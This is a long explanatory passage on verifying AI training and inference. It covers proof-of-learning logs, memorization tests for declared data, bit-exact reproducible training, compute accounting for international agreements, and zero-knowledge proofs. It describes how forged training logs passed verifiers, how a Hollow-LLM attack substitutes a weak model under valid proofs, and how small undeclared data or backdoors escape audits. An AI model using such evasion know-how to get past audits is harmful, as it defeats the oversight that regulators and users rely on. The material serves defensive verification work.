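Verifying international AI agreements raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) distinguishes correctness (operators use declared chips as they said they would) from completeness (inspectors know about all the chips that could train a model). Signed training records help with correctness, while the paper addresses completeness by looking for undeclared data centers through their electricity use.

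*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the operator of a declared data center shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run. For example, a site with 1,000 GPUs has 30,000 GPU-days available in a 30-day month. If verified records account for 29,000 of them, the remaining 1,000 aren't enough for a run that needs 5,000.

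This is a reasonable way to rule out a very large run, but it can't help the school. In the PAL*M tests, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took less than four and a half hours on one GPU, so more than 5,000 such runs would fit into the unexplained time.

### Accurate training records and unexpected behavior

Even a complete record of honestly labeled data describes only how the company trained the model. Suppose the company fine-tuned its model on lessons in which teachers give hints instead of answers. The record could confirm that the training used those lessons and the stated settings, but the model might still give pupils the answers, because a model doesn't always learn what its developer intended. Somebody has to test the model to find out, and an attested test can at least show that the score belongs to the model whose hash appears at the end of the training record.

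## Rechecking a training log

An auditor who doesn't trust the hardware behind a signed training record can repeat part of the training and compare the result with the developer's log. If the log includes checkpoints, the auditor can load one, train it on the recorded data with the recorded settings, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the auditor usually repeats only some of it. Readers normally can't recheck a photograph's edit history this way, because the published file doesn't include the earlier versions.

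Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) were the first to formalize this idea, in *Proof-of-Learning*. They meant it to let the owner of a stolen model prove having trained it, and to let a company that spread its training across other people's computers check the work done on them.

### What the trainer saves and the verifier repeats

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's errors on them, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. One pass through all the data is called an epoch. For a proof-of-learning, the trainer saves:

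- the weights, at regular intervals
- which examples went into each batch, in order
- hashes of those examples
- the settings, such as the model's architecture and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment

The trainer encrypts this log for the verifier, then signs and time-stamps it so that nobody can copy it and claim to have trained the model first. The data itself can stay private until the verifier asks for it, because the hashes prevent the trainer from substituting other examples later. The verifier then works through the log:

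1. The verifier checks the starting weights. A new model starts from random numbers, and a statistical test can show whether they fit the distribution the trainer claims. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a log of its own.
2. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. In each epoch, the verifier picks the segments with the largest movements and repeats them, starting from the earlier checkpoint.
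4. The verifier compares the result with the later checkpoint and accepts the segment if the distance between them is below a set limit.

Jia and colleagues chose the largest movements because honest training normally moves the weights a little at a time, while a patched-together log tends to have a big jump somewhere. In one test, checking the largest step in each epoch exposed a false log that contained a single jump. Checking the same number of steps at random would have found the jump once in 390 attempts.

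The requirement in step 1 would be awkward for the tutoring company, which fine-tuned a public model and would need that model's log too. Errors also accumulate along a chain of logs. If a check accepts an honest log 95% of the time, it accepts all three logs in an honest chain only 86% of the time.

### How much difference to allow

The verifier calculates the distance between two sets of weights in the same way as the distance between two points on a map. If a model had only two weights, with logged values of 0.50 and 0.20 and values of 0.53 and 0.24 when the training was repeated, the distance would be √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. For a larger model, the sum has one term for each weight.

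An honest trainer's distance is rarely zero, because different machines round differently and each step builds on the last. To measure this, Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each on 50,000 small pictures for 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps. They divided each distance by the distance between two models trained separately from different random starts, so a value near 1 means the weights are practically unrelated.

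Repeating one step of ResNet-20's training produced a difference of about 0.001, while repeating the whole run with the same starting weights, data order and settings produced a difference of 0.955. Software options meant to make training repeatable reduced this to 0.569, but they slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and didn't help with ResNet-50.

The verifier therefore has to repeat short segments and set a limit above the honest variation but far below 1. Shorter segments need more checkpoints. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which take up 1.1 MB at 32 bits each, so the tradeoff works out roughly as follows:

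| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Share of training repeated to check five segments per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 1.3% |
| 12 | 6,500 | 7 GB | 15% |
| 390 (one epoch) | 200 | 0.2 GB | 100%, because each epoch has only one segment |

Developers often save a checkpoint every epoch anyway. Jia and colleagues found that the difference stayed well below 1 at that spacing, so a log need not take extra storage. But at that spacing, the verifier would save no work by checking only part of the log. Storing the weights at half the precision halves the space they take.

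Storage requirements are much larger for language models. One checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, so a thousand checkpoints would take 140 TB. *SciCheck* (2026) limits storage by recording a single hash that covers all of an epoch's checkpoints and then keeping only the segments drawn for checking. The trainer never has to store more than one epoch's checkpoints at a time.

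### False logs that passed

Jia and colleagues argued, from experiments and an unproved conjecture, that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues produced forgeries that took less. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that those forgeries worked only if the verifier accepted long segments and a loose limit. But they also produced new forgeries that passed under a range of settings and took far less computation than the earlier ones. Some passed even when the verifier repeated every segment.

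Two assumptions had failed. The first was that a fixed limit can separate rounding noise from invalid training. Nobody has a precise model of how much noise an honest step produces, so to avoid rejecting honest logs, the verifier has to set the limit high enough for the noisiest honest steps. False steps can then stay below it too. The second was that the segments with the largest movements are a fair sample of the log. A forger who knows the selection rule can influence which segments the verifier repeats.

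A third assumption is that someone who has a model's final weights cannot construct a genuine training run that ends at exactly those weights using less computation than the original run. Fang and colleagues tried several ways of doing this and failed, but they could not prove it impossible.

They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how deep learning reaches its final weights. In the meantime, they recommended better models of the noise and more use of cryptography, such as making trainers commit to their data before the check. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to forgery as unsolved.

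### Did the declared data produce the model?

These forgeries matter most in a dispute over ownership, where the forger never did the training. The tutoring company did train its model, but the school worries that it left the pupils' messages out of the log. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this kind of lie, and also assumes a more determined opponent, who might spend more on the deception than on the training.

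The main test uses the fact that a language model briefly does better on text it has just trained on. Each training passage gets a score, which is the model's average error on text held out of training minus its error on that passage. Suppose the error on held-out text stays at 3.2 from one checkpoint to the next, while the error on a passage from the log falls from 3.19 to 3.0. The score rises from 0.01 to 0.2, which suggests that the model saw the passage between the two checkpoints.

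The researchers tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of three models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. A sample of 1% of the data was enough, so the new tests need about 1.3% as much computation as training.

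The same scores give an upper limit on how much declared data the developer skipped. The verifier picks a cutoff that 10% of held-out passages fall below. If the developer had skipped a whole segment, about 10% of its passages would fall below the cutoff too. If only 2% fall below it, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the segment. In the GPT-2 tests, this method could distinguish honest segments from ones where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

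Choi and colleagues also stop the developer from choosing the starting weights or the data order. The program computes them from the hashes of the training data, so changing one bit of one example changes both. Otherwise, a developer could tailor the data or its order to lead toward weights it had obtained in some other way.

Undeclared data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't run the memory test on text it doesn't have. When the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more in the form of computer code, the weights moved suspiciously far, and repeating the segment's training confirmed the problem. But they acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. The method therefore can't detect copyright violations or a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

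Random checks don't solve this either. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier repeats *n* segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Twenty checks therefore succeed 88% of the time when a tenth of the segments are false, but only 2% of the time when one in a thousand is.

The pupils' messages would probably be a small addition of this kind. However, the school has its own copy, so an auditor with access to the checkpoints could run the memory test on the messages and look for a sudden jump. This seems more promising than searching for unexplained movements in the weights, though it would work less well if the company had reworded the messages.

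The company would have to show the auditor its data, code and weights, and the auditor would need hardware that can repeat segments of the training run. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data doesn't exist until training starts and nobody can fix its order beforehand.

### Getting exactly the same weights

If rerunning the same training always gave identical weights, the verifier would not have to allow for noise. Both sides could compare short hashes instead of whole checkpoints, and any undeclared example that changed the weights would produce a mismatch.

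*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) does this by having the trainer share some rounding decisions. The trainer and auditor both calculate with extra digits and round after each layer of the model, which removes most of the differences between their results. But a value can fall almost exactly between two rounded numbers. If the trainer's machine gets 7.4999 and the auditor's gets 7.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 7 and 8. The trainer therefore records that it rounded this value down, and the auditor rounds down too.

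The researchers exactly reproduced the full training of a ResNet-50 and the fine-tuning of a GPT-2 model across three types of Nvidia GPU. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding records for GPT-2 took about 18 to 20 MB per step, compared with 2.78 GB for saving the weights at every step, as a strict proof-of-learning might require. The auditor used only about 20 to 25 of the recorded rounding decisions per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones the auditor will need.

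A dishonest trainer could still choose which way to round in those few cases. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the trainer too little influence to plant a particular backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), from the company Gensyn, removes the need for rounding records by fixing the order of the calculations. A matrix multiplication produces many separate sums. Gensyn's software, RepOps, lets a GPU work on different sums at the same time but always adds the numbers within each sum in the same order. This lengthened the training of a Llama model with a billion weights by 67% on one type of GPU and by 374% on an older one with less memory.

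In *Verde*, a customer gives the same training job to two or more companies. If their results differ, a referee compares the hashes of their checkpoints to find the first segment where they disagree. The companies repeat that segment with more frequent checkpoints, and the search continues this way until the referee has found a single step, and then a single operation within it, where they disagree. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints per round, each company repeats less than 6% of the training. The customer gets the right result if at least one of the companies is honest.

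The tutoring company could use this to check its cloud providers. It wouldn't directly help the school, because the company decides what data to give the providers. But an auditor with the declared lessons could repeat the whole fine-tuning run. RepOps more than doubled the time for fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights, so repeating a run like the one in the PAL\*M tests might take about ten hours. If the hashes matched, the auditor could rule out that the run had used undeclared messages, but not that messages had influenced the lessons.

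Exact repetition is also becoming possible for reinforcement learning. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a model-serving program, have made this kind of training fully reproducible with a project called slime. The paper calls exact reproducibility of large models an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit. Exact repetition removes the noise, but fixing the data order in advance remains difficult.

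### A training run that anyone can recheck

The 2025 version of RepOps worked only on a single GPU. In September 2026, Gensyn published a language model with 1.61 billion weights that was trained on many GPUs. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, and its training data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps are public. Anyone can repeat a training step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or a recent Mac and should get exactly the same bits.

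Besides fixing the order of addition, the software makes every machine treat extremely small numbers as zero. Apple's GPUs already do this, but Nvidia's normally don't. The software computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, because different machines otherwise produce different sequences from the same seed. It also arranges the training data in one fixed stream, regardless of how many machines share the work, so a single computer can reconstruct the batches that the whole cluster used.

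Repeating the entire run on one machine isn't feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues ask many people to check individual steps. They write that the final hash "definitively proves" the model was trained as declared, but that is true only if people they don't control have repeated every step. As they point out, a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, so even one unchecked step could matter.

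For a school, the published data would be as useful as the exact arithmetic, because the school could search it for its pupils' messages. A company with confidential data couldn't offer this. A possible compromise is the signed training record that Liu and Sharma tested on models with up to 2 billion weights. It includes hashes that let a checker find out whether a particular piece of text was in the training data without seeing the rest. It also stores a small fingerprint of the weights after each step. A false update would change the fingerprint unless it altered many weights at once, and altering many weights makes it easier to catch when a checker repeats the step.

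These models are still small. GLM-5.1, the model in Pour Demain's test audit, has more than 450 times as many weights as Open-1B.

### What governments might want from training logs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using training logs to enforce rules on AI development. The aim is to give governments high confidence that nobody is using large numbers of specialized AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. The proposal has three parts:

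- Software built into the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in their memory, which an inspector can later retrieve.
- Developers keep enough information about each run to prove how they produced the weights in the snapshots.
- Governments monitor the supply of chips so that nobody can secretly collect a large number of them.

In every log described so far, the developer decides which runs to include. The snapshots address this weakness, because if an inspector finds one that no declared run can explain, the developer has probably left a run out. The proposal wouldn't help the school, because it covers only very large runs and deliberately excludes consumer devices.

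Researchers have made the most visible progress on the second part. Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, built their tests for it, and Open-1B shows that exact repetition can work on a cluster. The chip snapshots are less advanced. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated their feasibility as medium and estimated that they would take one to five years. Each chip would save only its own share of the weights, either as a short hash on the chip or in full elsewhere.

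Shavit also wanted developers to be able to keep their models, data and settings confidential, which is difficult if an inspector has to repeat their training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests repeating the training in a data center that both sides trust. Inspectors could then verify almost everything about a run, including the architecture, data and settings, without the log being handed to a rival government. But the two sides would first have to agree on who builds and guards the data center.

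*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers repeating the training between randomly chosen neighboring checkpoints, and notes that researchers have done only limited testing of such methods. It also notes that most of this work assumes the program a developer submits really trains the model. If the program only appears to train it, an inspector who repeats the run will get matching weights even though the training never happened as described. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the training code as well as run it.

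## Zero-knowledge proofs of edits, inference and training

An inspector who repeats part of a training run has to see the data, the code and the weights. A zero-knowledge proof could remove that need, because it shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the machine that made it. However, making the proof usually takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

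### Proving that an edit was permitted

Under the C2PA standard, viewers of a cropped photograph have to trust the editing program that signed the new version. In *VerITAS*, Datta, Chen and Boneh replace the program's signature with a proof that the prover knows a photograph and a valid signature on it under a given camera's public key, and that a given edit turns this photograph into the published picture.

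The published picture, the edit and the camera's key are public. The original photograph and its signature stay secret, so readers learn nothing about a bystander whom the newspaper cropped out. The newspaper could also hide the camera's key to protect the photographer's identity. Readers' software would accept only edits on an approved list, such as the Associated Press's, which includes cropping, resizing and blurring faces. A permitted edit can still mislead. For example, cropping out one of two people can make the other seem to have been alone.

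The design still assumes that nobody can extract the camera's key or make the camera sign an image that didn't come through its lens. Nikon's Z6III signed such an image, the picture of the pug, and a proof based on it would have been valid.

Datta and colleagues tested 30-megapixel pictures of about 90 MB, a realistic size for a modern camera. Earlier systems had handled less than one megapixel. The slowest part is proving that the secret original has the hash the camera signed, because SHA-256 scrambles bits in ways that are hard to express as arithmetic. The researchers therefore designed a hash that uses mostly multiplication and addition. Cameras would need new firmware to use it.

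With this hash, a 12-core machine took 24 minutes to make the proof, but readers' software would need more than three minutes to check it. A second version took an hour to make and 0.2 seconds to check. It costs about $2.42 per picture and is better for a newspaper, which makes each proof once for thousands of readers. Proving the edit itself adds between one and six minutes, plus setup, and a browser can check that proof in about two seconds.

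A company that generates images on a server can do more of the proof work when it signs them. The editor's share then takes a few minutes and costs about nine cents, but signing needs at least 15 GB of memory, far more than a camera has. Editors need a large machine either way. *HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) reports that VerITAS needs up to 120 GB of memory and presents a successor designed to avoid this requirement.

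Newspapers that only crop pictures may not need zero-knowledge proofs. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) describes a kind of signature that requires less computation and stays valid after cropping, but not after blurring or resizing.

The same technique can protect details in a manifest. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) demonstrates a proof that someone took a photograph within a certain distance of a public landmark, without giving the exact location. Someone who filmed a protest could use this to show that the footage came from the right city without revealing which window they filmed from.

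### How a short proof can cover a long calculation

These proofs depend on random checks that catch almost any error. Suppose a company multiplies a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the list (5, 6), and says the result is (17, 39). A checker could recalculate both rows, but can also pick two random numbers, say 2 and 7, and use them to merge the rows:

2 × (1, 2) + 7 × (3, 4) = (23, 32)

The merged row gives 23 × 5 + 32 × 6 = 307. Merging the claimed results in the same way gives 2 × 17 + 7 × 39 = 307, so the claim passes. If the company had claimed (17, 40), the second total would have been 314 and the claim would have failed. When the checker picks its numbers from a very large range, a false result almost never passes. VerITAS uses this method for its hash, which involves a table of 128 rows and 30 million columns, so one merged row replaces 128.

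Running a language model also consists mostly of multiplying tables of numbers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that most systems for large models use a related method called sumcheck, which halves the problem in each round. A sum of 2²⁴ terms (about 17 million) takes 24 rounds. For functions that are awkward to express as arithmetic, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a published table. The prover usually takes the random numbers from a hash of the proof so far, so it can't simply choose convenient ones and doesn't need to exchange messages with the checker.

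The prover has to do much more computation because it must account for every intermediate number in the model, often using integers about 256 bits long on chips designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers.

### Identifying weights without showing them

A commitment is a short code that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) write in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that it must be hiding, meaning the code reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning its maker can't later show that it matches different data. A plain hash is binding but not fully hiding, because anyone who guesses the data can confirm the guess by hashing it. Commitments therefore usually mix in a secret random number.

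With commitments, the statement about the photograph can be adapted to models:

| | Edited photograph | Model's answer | Training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Published picture, edit, camera's key | Prompt, answer, commitment to the weights | Training method, commitments to the data and to the weights before and after |
| Secret | Original picture and its signature | Weights | Data and weights |
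| What the proof shows | The edit turns a signed original into the published picture | The committed weights turn the prompt into the answer | The method and data turn the old weights into the new ones |

The clinic's supplier could publish a commitment to its model and attach a proof to each summary. The patient's software would check the proof against the commitment, and the weights would stay secret. The check wouldn't require trust in the supplier's servers. Hardware attestation does, which is a serious weakness because the supplier owns the servers and can tamper with them.

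But the supplier could also commit to the cheaper model and correctly prove every answer it gave. Balan and colleagues point out that a proof of inference shows only that some model exists that gives this output. Even knowing the model's size doesn't rule out a weak substitute. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites the Hollow-LLM attack, which exploits the assumption that a model with a large published architecture does a correspondingly large amount of computation. The hidden weights can make most of that computation trivial while the proofs remain valid.

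Somebody therefore has to tie the commitment to a known model. *NanoZK* (2026) has the checker compare the commitment with the model's announced identity as part of its checking procedure. If the weights are public and the supplier reveals the random number, anyone can recompute the commitment. If the weights are secret, an auditor with confidential access has to do it, as with an ordinary hash.

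An auditor can also test a committed model without seeing its weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The developer commits before seeing the text, so they can't adjust the model to suit the test. For a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

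For the school, an auditor could use the pupils' messages as the test text and check whether the model's error on them is unusually low. This is similar to the memory test on a training log, except that the auditor doesn't see the weights. A normal error wouldn't prove that the company hadn't trained on the messages, since a model doesn't memorize everything it learns from.

### The cost of proving an answer

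In 2024, zkLLM showed that such proofs were possible for fairly large language models. It could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights in 803 seconds, with a proof of less than 200 KB. For a model with 7 billion weights, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a proving time of 388 seconds, a proof of 183 KB and a checking time of 2.4 seconds. More recent systems can prove a whole answer together instead of starting again for each new token. Xia and colleagues collected the reported costs:

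| System | Weights in the model | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | 124 million (GPT-2) | 0.68 seconds | Ordinary processor |
| DeepProve | 270 million (Gemma 3) | 0.69–0.94 seconds | Ordinary processor |
| Attestable | 31 billion (Gemma 4) | 0.019 seconds | One H100 GPU |

The systems use different hardware, security levels and rounding, so the figures are only roughly comparable. At DeepProve's best speed, the patient's 300-token summary would take about three and a half minutes to prove, and she could check the proof in a few seconds. But that speed is for a model with 270 million weights, which would probably write a poor summary. At the speed the company Attestable reports, proving a summary from a much more capable model would take about six seconds. Attestable's proofs are 4.4 to 7.9 MiB, large for a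 text message but manageable for a phone.

The largest model in these reports has 400 billion weights. According to Song, a system called FlashProve can prove that model's answers using about 72 times as much GPU time as an ordinary server needs to process the prompt. Attestation takes far less computation, so proofs make the most sense when the patient has good reason not to trust the hardware or its operator.

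Results from small models can be a poor guide to larger ones. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NanoZK's time for the attention component rose from 0.9 to 184 seconds when the model's internal width grew from 16 to 256. NanoZK's figure for GPT-2's width of 768 is a projection.

The choice of commitment also matters if today's cryptography weakens. zkLLM uses elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break, allowing a forger to prove false statements about the committed weights. FlashProve uses hashes instead, which Xia and colleagues consider plausibly safe against quantum computers. In their test on one block of a model, switching from elliptic curves to hashes made the proof about seven times larger but cut proving time by a third. The test also changed the type of numbers used, so the commitment may not account for the whole difference.

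### Rounding and spot checks

Most of these systems convert the model's numbers to integers, which are easier to prove things about. Commercial servers use floating-point numbers, which round differently, so the proof covers a close copy of the model that may choose different words. Song cites a system whose integer version chose the same next word as a high-precision original only about 85% of the time. If the floating-point model wrote the patient's summary, an honest supplier might be unable to prove it.

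One solution is to make the server's arithmetic match the proof. *Sable* (2026) proves bit-exact inference this way, but can't yet hide the weights because it has no zero-knowledge mode. Song instead leaves the server's arithmetic unchanged and lets each operation differ from the exact result by a small, published amount. The supplier's commitment also covers hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens, so the supplier couldn't secretly change those either.

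Song's method saves work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. If half the work is false, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a supplier that tried 2⁶⁴ times and kept its luckiest attempt would succeed with a probability of at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or less than one in two trillion. The guarantee doesn't cover a supplier that falsifies slightly less than half. Extending it to one that falsifies a tenth would take 691 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

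Proving one answer from a model with 600 million weights still took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating it. The proof was 8 MiB and took 11 seconds to check. Song suggests that suppliers commit to a record of every answer and then prove a randomly chosen 1%, which would roughly double their computation. Most patients would never receive a proof, but the clinic would be well protected against routine cheating. If the supplier used the wrong model for 500 summaries, the chance that none would be selected is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

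*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that gives up more certainty for speed. The supplier commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only the numbers along a path through the model. Checking takes 12 milliseconds. The 3.4 MB proof includes the weights on that path, so a supplier with a secret model would reveal part of it.

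### The cost of proving a training run

Spot checks of a training log can miss data that the developer added without declaring it. A proof of training could rule this out for the whole run if it covered every step from known starting weights to the final ones.

Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, can combine proofs of many training steps, so that a checker doesn't have to examine each one separately. According to Liang and colleagues, Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. The classifiers that Jia and colleagues trained to test proof-of-learning needed 78,000 steps. At 15 minutes per step, proving that many would take about two years and three months.

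Proving time depends heavily on the network. Balan and colleagues report that another system, zkDL, can prove a training step in less than a second for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 78,000 steps would take less than a day.

For language models, researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning with adapters, where most of the weights stay the same. *VeriLoRA* (2025) took 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step on one example, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. If the tutoring company trained its adapter on 1,000 lessons, one at a time, the proofs would take a day and a half to three days. VFT, a newer system in Xia and colleagues' survey, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, which would reduce the total to between five and nine hours. That seems practical for a company that fine-tunes a model a few times a year.

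Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a VeriLoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. With the same overhead and hardware, proving a month of training a large model from scratch would take about 83 years. In their tests, a fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens of text for a model with 13 billion weights also exceeded the memory of a 40 GB GPU. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every step of a large language model's training, so their method proves only how the finished model performs.

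Proofs can also confirm that a developer applied a safeguard. VeriDP, for example, proves that each training step limited the influence of individual examples and added the declared amount of noise, as differential privacy requires. It has worked on models with up to 11 million weights.

Like a signed training record, a proof of training can't rule out that the tutoring company's "lessons" contain pupils' messages, or that a model trained on those messages wrote the lessons.

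### Linking the steps together

To trace a summary or a tutoring program back to its original data, a checker would need proofs for several steps, each using the result of the one before. Balan and colleagues divided the process into six steps and reviewed the tools for each:

| Step | What existing tools can prove | What was still missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting raw data | A photograph is signed, or is a permitted edit of a signed one | Signing devices for other data; microphones that sign recordings were not on sale |
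| Preparing training data | A few operations, such as filtering and sorting | The full selection process and most format conversions |
| Training | A method and committed data produced the weights | Tools fast enough for large models |
| Evaluation | A committed model got a certain benchmark score | A practical way to hide the model's architecture |
| Inference | A committed model gave a certain answer | A practical way to hide the model's architecture |
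| Removing data after training | The developer removed an example and updated the model | Evidence that users get the updated model |

Nobody had connected all six. The researchers identified two main gaps between steps. One is between the raw data and the training data, because developers discard some files and convert the rest. A developer might use an AI filter to remove private messages and would then have to prove that the filter ran correctly on every file. A signature on each original file wouldn't show which files passed the filter.

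The other gap lies between training and inference. A proof of training shows that a properly trained model exists, but a pupil using the tutoring program also needs evidence that this model is giving the answers. Both proofs can in principle refer to the same commitment, but they often use different proof systems and round the weights differently, so an extra proof may be needed to show that the two sets of weights correspond. The ZKAudit system already links training and inference directly. Its estimated costs ranged from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456 for a study of how the model would have behaved with different data.

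Proofs of removal would be useful if the school discovered that the company had used its pupils' messages. The company could prove that a message was no longer in the training set and that its influence had been removed. However, the school would have to check every later update in case the company added the message again. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could do this for the school.
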